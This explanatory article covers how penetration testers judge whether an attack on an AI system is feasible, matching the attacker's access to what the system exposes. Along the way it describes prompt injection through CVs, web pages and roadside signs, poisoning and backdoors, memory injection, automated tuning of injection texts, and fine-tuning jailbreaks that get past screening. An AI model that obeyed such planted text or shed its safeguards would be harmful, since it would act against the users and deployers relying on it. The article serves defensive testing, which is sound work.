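# Feasibility of attack paths in threat models for AI systems: matching attacker capability to system exposure

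## What does it mean to say that an AI system can be penetrated?

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find out whether a real attacker could get past the defenses, and what would follow if one did. Companies and governments have long ordered such tests for their networks, servers and applications, and the same question now comes up for AI systems, such as chatbots that answer customers, assistants that sort security alerts, and models that steer vehicles. It is less obvious what counts as success with these systems, because someone who can give a model any input, or change the model itself, can nearly always make it misbehave. A tester who reports that an AI system can be penetrated therefore also needs to argue that the attack was feasible, meaning that a plausible attacker could carry it out against the system as it actually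 runs.

### What a penetration test has to prove

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a manual for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that predates the current generation of AI, distinguishes scanning for weaknesses from exploiting them. A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with databases of known flaws and lists possible matches, many of which are false alarms. A penetration tester takes a suspected flaw and tries to use it. If the attempt works, the tester has confirmed the flaw and can show what it exposes. If the flaw can't be exploited, the tester moves on to another. By this standard, a weakness counts once someone has shown that it is usable and that using it has consequences. Many exploits at first yield only some extra information about the network or a foothold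 for further attempts.

A test also imitates a particular kind of attacker. In the outsider scenarios of Scarfone and colleagues, the testers start with little more than a list of network addresses, gather the rest from public sources, and usually have to get through a firewall. In the insider scenarios, they start behind the firewall with the access and information of an ordinary employee or, if the test calls for it, an administrator. An employee may easily exploit a flaw that an outsider can't reach, so a finding that a system is vulnerable is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend testing the most damaging attacks as well as the most likely ones, including attacks by malicious administrators, so it can be reasonable to assume a attacker with extensive access. But it is a mistake to test with an administrator's access and then report the result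 as something an outsider could do.

### Who the attacker is and what they have

Security specialists write these assumptions down in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, and what they can read or change. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) also includes what the system assumes it can trust. The survey reviews 274 papers on AI agents, which are systems in which a language model plans and then acts through software tools. The attacker's capability is the access, knowledge, skill, time and money that the threat model grants them.

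NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists three attacker goals: disrupting a service, making the system perform badly in a way that suits the attacker, and extracting private information. For systems that generate text or images, it adds a fourth, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

It is useful to distinguish what an attacker knows about a system from what they can read and what they can change. Knowledge includes facts such as which model the system runs or how the developer trained it. Reading means seeing some part of the system, such as its replies, its logs, or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Researchers usually combine knowledge and reading into a single scale. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the attacker has all of the model's weights. Gray-box access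 is between the two and might include the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and Shahriar and colleagues found that most of the attacks in their survey succeed with black-box access. White-box tests rely on much stronger assumptions, and researchers run them mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case.

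Neither term specifies what the attacker can change. Someone who downloads a publicly released model can read every weight and edit their own copy, but this doesn't change the copy on the deployer's servers. Even so, NIST notes that seeing the training data, code or parameters can be crucial to a stronger attack even when the attacker can't modify any of them, and that inputs tuned on an open model sometimes work on closed models too.

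An attacker may control the queries sent to the model, the documents and web pages the system reads while running, part of the training data, or the model's parameters. Shahriar and colleagues point out that agents give attackers more options, because an attacker might also write to an agent's stored memory, operate a tool the agent calls, or send it messages while posing as another agent. An attacker who can do one of these things cannot necessarily do the others.

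Exposure is the system's counterpart to attacker capability. It consists of the parts of the deployed system that a given attacker can reach, either directly or through something the system later reads or loads. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict how an environment will respond to actions, lists parts that an attacker might reach, including training examples, observations, memory, parameters, logs and user feedback, but few attackers can reach all of them.

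Papers on AI security commonly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attack's stated goal under the test conditions. Even when measured carefully, this rate is hard to interpret without a threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that sense and act in the physical world, warns against comparing rates across different attackers or different goals. One paper might measure how often a trigger hidden during training sets off a chosen action, and another how much a visual patch degrades a robot's work. A higher number for the trigger would not make it the greater danger, because planting it requires access to the training process, while using the patch only requires getting near the robot.

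### Changing behavior without breaking in

Conventional testing developed around software whose behavior is written out in code. To make such software misbehave, an attacker usually has to gain control of an account, server or database first. An attacker can sometimes make a language model misbehave without that control. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. The model receives the developer's instructions and everybody else's text as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Nothing in that process separates instructions from material to work on. Databases had a related weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in a web form and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with queries that keep commands and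 data apart. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever find an equally complete fix for language models.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the user types the adversarial instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone places them in content that the system later reads. David C gives the example of an applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve it for interview. The applicant can change only the CV, cannot see the tool's instructions or the score it gives, and need not know which model it runs.

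Attackers can also reach an AI system through its cameras and other sensors. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers robots that plan their movements with a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. The attacker leaves a written note in the robot's field of view to redirect its task, without touching its software or network. Attacks on vision systems can also work without words. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition and black and white stickers that misled a road-sign detector. People have tried cruder methods outside laboratories. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits. None of those methods involves breaking into a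 server, though the figure counts only attempts and doesn't show how many worked.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training data, or reference data that the system consults, so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. Often the aim is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for tampering with the model itself, for instance by offering developers a doctored pre-trained model. Whether poisoning requires a break-in depends on where the data come from. Developers of large models collect much of their data from the public web, where an attacker can publish material without breaking into the developer's systems.

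### A definition based on what the system is for

Nobody stole a password or took over a server, so a conventional test report would have little to record about the recruiter's tool, even though the wrong candidate has an interview. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) proposes a criterion of success that covers such cases. According to the paper, existing frameworks describe how to run a test, catalog attack techniques or help organizations manage risk, but none defines when manipulated behavior amounts to penetration.

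Their definition starts from the operational objective, which is the outcome the system is there to preserve. For example, a face-recognition gate should admit only authorized people, and an assistant that triages security alerts should escalate the serious ones. The definition then turns to what they call AI-governed behavior, which is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, such as a classification, a summary, a ranking, or a tool call. It covers the whole system because a later check may neutralize a bad model output, and an output that looks harmless may do damage once another program or a person acts on it.

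Allahbakhsh and colleagues define an adversarial influence path as a feasible sequence of actions, available to the attacker under a specified threat model, that affects AI-governed behavior. The sequence can run through computing resources, inputs, data, the physical environment, tools, memory, or the people who work with the system. Credential theft still qualifies as one kind of influence path. They define penetration as "the feasible induction of AI-governed behavior" that violates at least one operational objective under an explicit threat model. To claim a successful penetration, the tester has to demonstrate the whole chain from the attacker's action through the system's behavior to the violated objective.

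This definition is a recent proposal, dating from July 2026, and not a standard. It comes with a worked example but no results from a series of real tests, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues list specifying objectives and measuring success among the open problems. If the owner never wrote an objective down, or wrote only that the assistant should be trustworthy, the tester can't show that anything definite was violated. The paper rejects such general statements and calls for settling testable objectives first. Even so, the same manipulated summary could be a penetration at one company and a quality problem at another. That seems right in terms of consequences, but it will make findings harder to compare than a list of stolen files.

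### Three marks of a weak claim

The most important word in the definition is "feasible". Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider a penetration claim weak if it assumes unrealistic access, ignores the constraints of the deployment, or depends on arbitrary manipulation that the attacker could not carry out.

Suppose a tester rewrites the system prompt of a public chatbot and reports that customers can make it insult people. Customers cannot edit that prompt, so the tester has assumed access that they lack. If the tester instead switches off a filter that runs in production, or gives the model a tool that it lacks in the live system, the attacker may be realistic, but the system tested is not the one the owner deployed. A tester can also get the attacker and the system right but exaggerate the attack, for example by rewriting an entire reference library when the attacker could only add one comment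 to one page.

In the paper's example, changing a model's weights may be a valid influence path for an attacker who has compromised the model repository, the store from which the deployer loads model files. It is not valid if the threat model includes only external user access. The act and the damage are the same in both cases, and only the attacker's position differs. Planting a page of text on the web may be a valid path for someone with no account on the system, even though it looks far less threatening than editing weights, if the target is an agent that routinely retrieves web content and follows it. Whether a claim that a system can be penetrated holds therefore depends on the match between what the attacker can do and what the system exposes, not on technical difficulty or severity of outcome. A tester who did edit the weights may still have a sound finding about a compromised repository,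 so long as the tester reports it as such and somebody could plausibly compromise that repository.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues judge feasibility relative to the threat model, but the tester may write that model. Almost any attack is feasible on paper if the model grants the attacker enough access. They guard against this by warning about unrealistic access, but the paper offers no measure of realism, so whether the assumed access is realistic has to be settled by argument and evidence.

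### Why a model error is not yet a penetration

Two driving cases from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) show what counts as penetrating an AI system and what doesn't. The researchers edited real street scenes, gave a vision-language model six camera views and a short command, and had it choose a driving action.

In one scene, the command was to drive forward and a sign read "Road Closed". The model, running without the paper's protective framework, chose to drive on. In a real car, that mistake could kill someone, but the sign was accurate and the scene contains no attacker. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would classify this as a non-security model failure, one of five possible outcomes in their scheme. NIST's taxonomy likewise excludes flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures outside adversarial use. The distinction affects the choice of remedy. *Towards Safe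 World Models* pairs non-adversarial failures with remedies such as better calibration, wider coverage and monitoring, while a defense against attackers has to account for people who adapt once they learn how it works.

In the other scene, the command was to drive ahead, and a roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT" with an arrow. The unprotected model turned right. The picture alone cannot establish that this was an attack, although it looks much more like one. If a shop put up the billboard to attract customers, the wrong turn was an accident. The turn supports a provisional claim of penetration if the threat model describes someone who can put text beside a road and wants to divert vehicles, and if the car's operational objective is to keep to the passenger's route. The claim is provisional because the test used edited images and a model without safeguards. The paper's protected version treated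 the billboard as irrelevant and drove straight on. A deployed car might also check each turn against a planned route, in which case the billboard could mislead the model without changing the car's path.

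## How do testers match an attacker's capability to what a system exposes?

Testers compare two lists. One covers everything that shapes the behavior they are worried about and who can change each item. The other covers what the attacker starts with and what the attacker could gain from there. If something on the attacker's list would change the behavior, the testers have a candidate attack path to test.

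Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate the comparison with a hypothetical AI assistant for a security operations center, the team that watches an organization's systems for intrusions. The assistant summarizes alerts, looks up threat information, recommends a severity level for each incident and starts playbooks, which are prepared responses to common situations. A person has to approve destructive actions, but the assistant still influences which incidents the analysts look at.

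### Working back from the objective

Testers start with the operational objective, which must be specific enough for them to observe a violation. In the example, the assistant must have sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation before it downgrades a high-severity incident, closes it, or excludes it from escalation.

Testers next list the behaviors that serve this objective. The obvious one is recommending a severity level, but the assistant also ranks incidents, suppresses duplicate alerts, recommends closing cases and chooses the evidence for its summaries. Any of these could cause a serious incident to be overlooked. A tester who checked only severity levels would miss an attack that left the level at "high" but removed the most alarming evidence from the summary.

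Testers then list every input and resource that shapes those behaviors. The assistant depends on its system prompt, the model's weights, detection rules, playbooks, company policies and analysts' commands. It also reads material that arrives while it works, such as log entries, email headers, web addresses, ticket comments and threat reports from public websites. Testers also list accounts, servers and databases, because anyone who takes one over can change what it supplies to the model.

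Testers record who can write to each input. Allahbakhsh and colleagues treat detection rules, authenticated commands, approved playbooks and policies as trusted inputs. They treat logs, headers, web addresses, user-submitted comments and outside reports as untrusted or only partly trusted. Intruders choose their own filenames, domain names and command-line arguments, and a security tool has to collect this text because it is evidence of what the intruders did.

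This record is more useful if it covers individual fields as well as whole sources. In a single log entry, the organization's software may write the time while the intruder picks the filename. An outsider can influence a ticket comment if employees paste suspicious emails into tickets, but perhaps not if analysts write every comment themselves.

Finally, the testers compare the record with the attacker's starting access. The attacker in the example is an outsider who has no account on the platform, can't see the system prompt or the internal playbook definitions, and can't modify the weights. That rules out most of the list, leaving only text in logs, headers, filenames and web pages, all of which the assistant reads.

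### Which attackers can write to what

A system exposes different parts to different attackers. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe five roles: a public user, a remote attacker who writes content the system later reads, an insider, a supplier, and someone physically near the system. The table compares these roles across six surfaces, the parts of a system through which someone might influence it. It covers what each role can change before any break-in, and its conditions reflect common ways of building these systems.

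| Attacker's role | Prompts | Retrieved content | Memory | Tools | Training data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Yes | If the system searches users' uploads or posts | If the system saves what users tell it | Only by steering the model's use of them | If the developer trains on chats or feedback | No |
| Outside author of content | No | If the system fetches the page, email or log entry | If the system saves what it reads | Only by steering the model's use of them | If the developer collects the content | No |
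| Insider | Usually | If the job includes editing the knowledge base | If the job includes managing stored records | If the job includes configuring them | If the job includes labeling or preparing data | If the job includes write access to the model repository |
| Supplier | If it supplies prompt templates | If it supplies a data feed | If it supplies the memory software | If it supplies the tool | If it supplies a dataset | If it supplies the model |
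| Person near a sensor | If the system takes spoken or written instructions from its surroundings | Rarely | If the system saves what it senses | Only by steering the model's use of them | If the developer trains on recordings | No |

Most of the cells contain an "if", so a tester can't copy a row into a threat model without checking the deployment. For example, whether an agent saves chats to memory is a design decision that can matter a great deal. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that an attack named MINJA used only ordinary queries to get malicious entries into agents' memory in 98.2% of attempts. That figure measures whether the entry got in. To harm anyone else, the attacker also needs an agent that shares memory between users.

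Three of the roles have the same entry in the tools column because of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it. An outsider who plants text in a web page has no access to the ticketing system, but if the text causes the assistant to close a ticket, the assistant does so with its own legitimate permissions. Testers should therefore record which tools the model can use, and with what permissions, as part of what an outsider might influence.

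One person can also hold several roles. Anyone with a chatbot account can publish a web page too, so testers whose threat model grants an attacker only one of these abilities should explain why.

### Adding up what the attacker can gain

Starting access is often not enough for an attack, and attackers use one success to make the next possible. Testers can account for this with a simple procedure:

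1. List the attacker's initial access and knowledge.
2. Look through the known attack steps for any whose conditions the attacker already meets, and add what each one yields to the list.
3. Repeat with the longer list until a pass adds nothing.
4. Check whether anything on the final list can change one of the behaviors that serve the objective, in a way that violates it.

In symbols, let *F* be the facts about the deployed system and *A*₀ the attacker's initial access and knowledge. Each pass produces a new list:

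*A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ ∪ {result of *s* : every condition of step *s* is in *A*ₙ ∪ *F*}

The procedure stops when a pass adds nothing new, so that *A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ. This must happen eventually, because each earlier pass adds at least one item and the list of known steps is finite. A single missing condition blocks a step, but a different step may yield the same result.

Security researchers automate this kind of reasoning with attack graphs, which show how each step in an intrusion makes others possible. MulVAL, a widely used open-source program, takes facts about a network and rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the attacker gains this", and works out what follows. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, added rules for attacks on machine learning. One rule covers an attacker who finds a misleading input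 by repeatedly querying a model and looking at its decisions. It requires only a malicious person, a model with the relevant weakness, query access and knowledge of the model's task. The rule for one particular poisoning attack has ten conditions, including that the attacker can write to the training data and its labels and that the organization keeps retraining the model.

Bitton and colleagues ran these rules on a simplified, vulnerable network in which an outsider wants a model to give wrong answers. The program found two attack paths. In the first, the attacker queries the internet-facing prediction service to search for an input that misleads the model. In the second, the attacker poisons the training data. A firewall blocks outsiders from the database that holds this data but lets the organization's web server through. The attacker therefore exploits a flaw in the web server to take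 control of it, connects from there to the database, and exploits a second flaw to alter the data. The organization retrains its model every hour, so the altered data soon affect the live system. The poisoning path requires both flaws, so fixing either one would close it, though the query path would stay open.

Testers can use the same reasoning to determine whether an outside user can change a model's weights. Suppose the user has an ordinary account on a public chatbot. The initial list contains the ability to send prompts and read replies. With enough queries, the user may be able to build an imitation of the model. Bitton and colleagues list this attack among those that require only query access and limited knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The user can edit the imitation freely and use it to look for inputs that also mislead the original. None of this gives the user write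 access to the model repository, so the procedure ends without finding a way to change the original weights.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, set the same limit for an attacker who can only send requests to a model or service. This attacker can't modify source code or configuration "without an additional compromise". The path to the weights opens only if the tester demonstrates that compromise. For example, the chatbot might be able to search internal documents, one of which contains a password for the repository. The tester would have to show that a user can obtain the password, that it still works, and that it allows writing as well as reading. The next pass would then add write access, and the tester could go on to check whether the deployer loads the altered file. It isn't enough to remark that attackers sometimes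 steal passwords. (If the developer trains on users' conversations, the user already has some influence over the weights, but much less control than someone who can edit the file.)

### The path to a missed escalation

For the security assistant, the procedure identifies a path the outsider can take without breaking into the assistant's own infrastructure. The outsider can register a domain, publish a page there, and cause activity on the target's network that involves the domain. Allahbakhsh and colleagues suggest a page that looks like an ordinary software-update notice but contains instructions for automated systems to treat related alerts as false positives.

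When the activity sets off an alert, the assistant looks up the domain and reads the page, which puts the attacker's text in the model's context. This step works only if the assistant fetches pages from unfamiliar domains. If the model treats the text as an instruction rather than as evidence about the incident, the attacker gains some influence over its summary, its severity recommendation and its use of the ticketing tools. The assistant then rates the incident below the threshold for escalation or leaves out the signs of compromise, and no analyst investigates it in time. The attacker never gains access to the system prompt, the weights or an analyst's account.

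Each link depends on something a tester can check. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose running the alert first without the planted text, to confirm that the assistant escalates it, and then many times with the text in place. Without the first run, the tester could not tell whether the attack had worked or the assistant underrates such incidents anyway. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also decide in advance what counts as failure, excluding clumsy wording in a summary and severity ratings that an analyst would merely have set differently.

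One of Allahbakhsh and colleagues' failure criteria seems to make it too easy for a tester to claim a violation. They count it as a violation if the assistant recommends closing the incident despite evidence of compromise. But the objective only prohibits closing an incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation, and the analyst may reject the recommendation. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would answer that bad advice can materially contribute to a bad human decision, which they count as an indirect violation. That is plausible, particularly if the summary also hides the evidence the analyst would need. Still, a tester who wants to claim a missed escalation should follow the ticket to the end to see what the analyst did.

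Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, apply this kind of analysis to several agents working together. They extended MulVAL with facts about which agents take input from users, which interact with the internet, which tools each has and how they pass information to each other. They then generated attack graphs for a trip planner and an automatic email responder, including paths that ended in stolen data or misleading advice. An attacker who influences one agent may reach another through shared memory, even if the second agent never reads anything from outside the system.

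### What the procedure can miss

If the procedure finds no path, it has ruled out only paths made of steps on the testers' list. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) compared MulVAL's rules with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attack techniques. The rules covered less than a quarter of the techniques, and the survey concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk. New attacks on AI systems appear quickly, so a list of steps for these systems is likely to have gaps too.

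Writing the rules takes a lot of work, and researchers have begun to use AI for part of it. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) keeps MulVAL's reasoning engine but has an AI system draft the rules from natural-language descriptions. The study checks whether the resulting paths are structurally valid and relevant to real weaknesses. A path can pass that check and still fail against a live system, because a rule may omit a condition that matters in practice.

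The procedure can also find paths that a real attacker could not complete. Its reasoning is monotonic, meaning that the attacker's list only grows, but real attackers lose access when someone changes a password, blocks an account or notices the intrusion. The procedure also treats each step as either available or not, while a planted instruction might work on one attempt in ten. Counting that step as available may be reasonable if the attacker can try repeatedly without consequences, but probably isn't if the first failure alerts an analyst. A path found this way is therefore a reason to run a test, which has to show that the steps work in sequence in the same deployment.

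### When testers receive a step for free

Testers sometimes skip the early part of an attack path. In an assumed breach test, the organization gives them a foothold inside its network so that they can spend their time on what an intruder could do next. Reni's *Assumed Breach Assessment Explained*, a guide from the security company Strobes, recommends this for testing internal detection and the barriers between parts of a network. An assumed breach test is the wrong test for finding out whether an outsider could get in. Secureworks' *Internal Penetration Test*, a description of a commercial service, lists possible starting points such as a malicious employee, a breached server at the edge of the network, a compromised computer and a compromised credential.

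Testers can also receive help partway through. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025), part of a framework for simulated attacks on financial institutions, uses the term "leg-up" for access or information that the institution gives testers who can't advance on their own. Before the test, their plan must list the prerequisites and possible leg-ups for each expected attack path. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for such tests in the financial sector, also allows occasional leg-ups if the authority overseeing the test agrees.

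The reason for the leg-up affects what the finding means. According to the ECB, testers may get stuck because they run out of time, because they don't know enough about the business, or because the institution has protected itself. The active phase of a TIBER-EU test lasts at least 12 weeks, and some real attackers can wait much longer, so running out of time is weak evidence that the step is impossible. If a defense stopped the testers, the full path did not work for them, and whatever they achieve after the leg-up shows what would happen if that defense failed. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) therefore requires the final report to include any leg-ups and both the failed and successful attack paths.

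Findings from these tests depend on the access testers were given. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use the term "conditional penetration" for a violation that occurs only under specific configurations, permissions or other assumptions, and a granted foothold is one such assumption. Suppose an organization gives its testers a password for the model repository, and they replace the assistant's weights with a version that ignores serious incidents. They have shown that someone with that password can defeat the assistant's purpose, but not that an outsider can get the password.

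The finding is still useful because it might reveal that the organization loads model files without checking where they came from, which is a problem however an attacker gets in. The test also directly supports a claim about insiders whose jobs give them the password. For a claim about outsiders, the testers need separate evidence that an attacker could get the same credential. A stolen password that only lets someone read the repository would not complete the path.

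### Other ways of describing the attacker

Published schemes for describing attackers differ in how much of this matching they do. Bitton and colleagues' scheme is the most detailed about access, listing eleven kinds of access and eight kinds of knowledge. The kinds of access include the model itself, raw data, training data, labels, a similar dataset from elsewhere, and the scenes or objects a sensor picks up. The scheme also separates attackers who see only a model's decisions from those who also see its confidence scores. Knowledge ranges from every detail of the system to a general idea of its task.

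In Bitton and colleagues' MulVAL rules, anyone who can read the deployed model file also knows the model, but an attacker can know it without access to the file if the organization uses a public model. The rules also distinguish read access from write access. To build a system for scoring attacks, Bitton and colleagues asked eight security experts to compare the kinds of access, and the experts considered the deployed model file the hardest to obtain. The list of kinds of access dates from 2021 and doesn't include an agent's memory, its tools or the documents it retrieves. A tester of the security assistant would have to add these because they matter most there.

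Chu's survey of AI agents describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. The attacker may be external, semi-trusted (a user with legitimate but limited access, for example) or in the supply chain, with knowledge ranging from black-box to white-box. The goal may be to extract private data, alter the agent's behavior or disrupt its operation. Persistence is whether the attacker uses a single interaction or a campaign over many sessions. The attacker in the security assistant example is external, has roughly black-box knowledge and wants to alter behavior.

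Persistence is a useful addition, because a path that needs hundreds of queries isn't open to someone who gets a single interaction. But the four labels are too coarse to establish a match, because they can describe an outsider who can plant text but not whether this particular agent will read it. Chu goes further with a table of six kinds of actor (developers, operators, users, other agents, suppliers and the environment) and the parts of an agent that each could attack. These actors don't form a single scale from weak to strong. A malicious supplier and a malicious operator expose the system to different attacks, so a tester can't assume that one can do everything the other can just because both are powerful.

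Huang and colleagues' framework assigns a feasibility level to each technique in ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI systems. It bases the level on the security controls that an assessor can find in a project's files, such as authentication settings and limits on the number of requests. Stronger controls can lower the level but never raise it. The framework considers three types of attacker: a supply-chain attacker, an attacker who can only send requests to a model or service, and an insider with authorized access to data.

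Huang and colleagues stress that the feasibility level is not a probability and doesn't predict how often attackers will try a technique or whether they would find it worthwhile. This is sensible because a technique can be easy to carry out against a system that nobody wants to attack, and a determined attacker may attempt a hard one. The level does depend on what the files show. If they contain no evidence of a control that the framework considers essential, the technique receives the highest feasibility level, even if the organization running the software has that control elsewhere. Huang and colleagues evaluated the framework on five public open-source projects and could not observe their real deployments.

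Huang and colleagues also use "feasibility" more narrowly than it is used in a penetration claim. They assume that the attacker already occupies the relevant position and can try the technique repeatedly, and they assess only whether the controls would allow it. A high feasibility level for tampering with a model file therefore applies to someone who can already influence how the organization gets its models. To make the same claim about a member of the public, a tester would still have to show how that person gets into the supply chain.

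## What can an attacker do with only ordinary user access?

A user with an account on a hosted AI system can send prompts, upload files, read the replies and try again as often as the provider's rate limits allow. They can't read or edit the model's weights, change the system prompt or open another user's conversation. Some users get a model to output its system prompt, but they still can't change it.

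Most of what an attacker does with an account stays within the attacker's own session. A user who talks a chatbot into insulting them affects only their own conversation, which nobody else sees. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes direct prompt injection as typically limited to the attacker's own task for this reason.

Whether such an attack counts as a penetration depends on the operational objective. If the objective is that a model never helps with serious crimes, one user who gets that help has violated it, because the harm happens outside the system. If a company's chatbot can issue refunds, a user who persuades it to give an undeserved one has harmed the company without affecting anyone else's session. But if the objective is that every customer gets correct answers, the attacker has to change what other customers receive, and an ordinary prompt doesn't do that.

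### What repeated queries are worth

An attacker who plans to plant instructions in an email or a web page can first use an ordinary account to test many versions on the same model, then plant the one that works best. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) measured how well such tuning works. The study used AgentDojo, a test environment in which an agent does everyday tasks with simulated tools while the attacker's text sits in something the agent reads. In each of four settings (office work, banking, travel and team chat), it combined five ordinary tasks with four attacker goals, for a total of 80 task pairs. An account alone is not enough to carry out these attacks, because the attacker also has to get the text in front of the agent.

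The researchers compared two ways of tuning the text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) requires white-box access. It surrounds the attacker's goal with 30 extra tokens, uses the model's weights to estimate which substitutions would make the desired reply more likely, and keeps the best candidate at each of 800 steps. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) requires only black-box access. One language model writes candidate texts, the target agent responds to them, and another model scores the responses. The first model then revises the most promising candidates, for up to five rounds.

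Hofer and colleagues define attack success rate as the fraction of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's target action. AgentDojo checks this by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards, for example to see whether an email was sent. Hofer and colleagues also report Success@4, the fraction of test cases in which at least one of four attempts succeeds, with a newly tuned text for each attempt. The two measures can differ a lot. If exactly one of the four attempts succeeded on every test case, the attack success rate would be 25% and Success@4 would be 100%.

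On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, texts tuned to work across many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time with TAP and 24.1% with GCG. Texts tuned to a single known task did about as well, at 44.6% and 23.0%. TAP had less access to the model than GCG but succeeded nearly twice as often.

Access to the weights is still not a disadvantage, since an attacker who has them can run TAP too. The methods also differ in more than access, because TAP used GPT-5 to write its texts. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, TAP's success rate across many tasks fell to 10.7%, well below GCG's. GCG did about as well when it chose substitutions at random, so it gained little from the weights. These results suggest that a good writer with query access can beat an attacker who makes poor use of white-box access.

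GPT-5 was much harder to attack. TAP's success rate was 4.7% with texts tuned across tasks and 4.5% with texts tuned to one task. Success@4 was higher, at 30.0% (24 of the 80 pairs) for texts tuned across tasks and about 14% for texts tuned to one task. The 4.7% rate is the better estimate of success for an attacker who plants one text without knowing how good it is. An attacker who can test several texts on a copy of the agent and discard the failures has a chance closer to 30%, although a text that worked once may not work again.

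Hofer and colleagues tested how an attacker would do without querying the target. They built GCG attacks on small open models and tried them on GPT-5, where fewer than 1% succeeded. In a separate test, they took attacks that had already worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. Between 24.7% and 36.0% succeeded on a larger model from the same family, but fewer than 2% did on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.7% of the attacks tuned across tasks succeeded.

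The paper concludes that needing query access to the target is a meaningful barrier for attackers, but it tested transfer only for GCG, whose texts are full of odd strings of tokens. TAP's texts are readable English and might transfer better. The barrier is low for a commercial model, since anyone can open an account and query it. It matters more for a private model that outsiders can't reach.

In this study, "black-box" describes only the attacker's access to the model. The attacker also knows the agent's prompt templates and the tools it can call, which a member of the public would often have to guess. The researchers kept the travel setting out of the tuning, and none of TAP's multi-task texts succeeded on GPT-5 in that setting. A tester who claims that an ordinary user could mount this attack should therefore show where the user would learn how the agent works.

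Using GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini to write the attack texts raised the success rate of the multi-task attack on GPT-5 from 0.4% to 4.7%. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-6. These may resist the attacks better, but attackers can also use them to write the texts.

### Paying to train a copy of the model

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes a service in which the customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired outputs and chooses some training settings, and the provider trains a specialized version of its model. The customer influences that version's weights without ever seeing them.

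Providers screen the uploaded examples for harmful content. OpenAI's screening rejected a whole job if it flagged a single example, according to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025). In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues still got harmful training data past the screening of both OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, which offered Claude 3 Haiku, by mixing about 2% harmful examples into otherwise harmless data. Google's Vertex AI, which they also tested, had no such screening.

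A fine-tuning job on these services cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The researchers then gave the tuned models 60 harmful requests and scored how willing the models were to answer and how useful their answers were. The most effective method consistently scored near the maximum, and most of the OpenAI models they checked kept their general abilities.

This is strong evidence that a paying customer could remove a provider's safeguards against misuse. But the customer has changed only their own version of the model, and everyone else still uses the original. Murphy and colleagues state that their threat model is misuse, where the attacker wants a model that will help with harmful tasks. A tester could not cite this result as evidence that one customer can corrupt another's assistant.

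Fine-tuning can also help an attacker reach other people indirectly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack by Labunets and colleagues that uses the training loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the uploaded answers. Fine-tuning services report this number to the customer. The researchers used it to improve prompt injections against closed models, since it is a more precise signal than chat replies. As with the texts that TAP writes, the attacker still needs a way to get the finished injection to someone else's agent.

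This exposure is shrinking at OpenAI. The company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new organizations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 it cut off existing customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can train until January 6, 2027, according to a notice quoted on the company's developer forum in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. A tester who assumes that a new customer can still fine-tune an OpenAI model this way therefore gives the attacker access that the company no longer sells.

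### Votes that become training data

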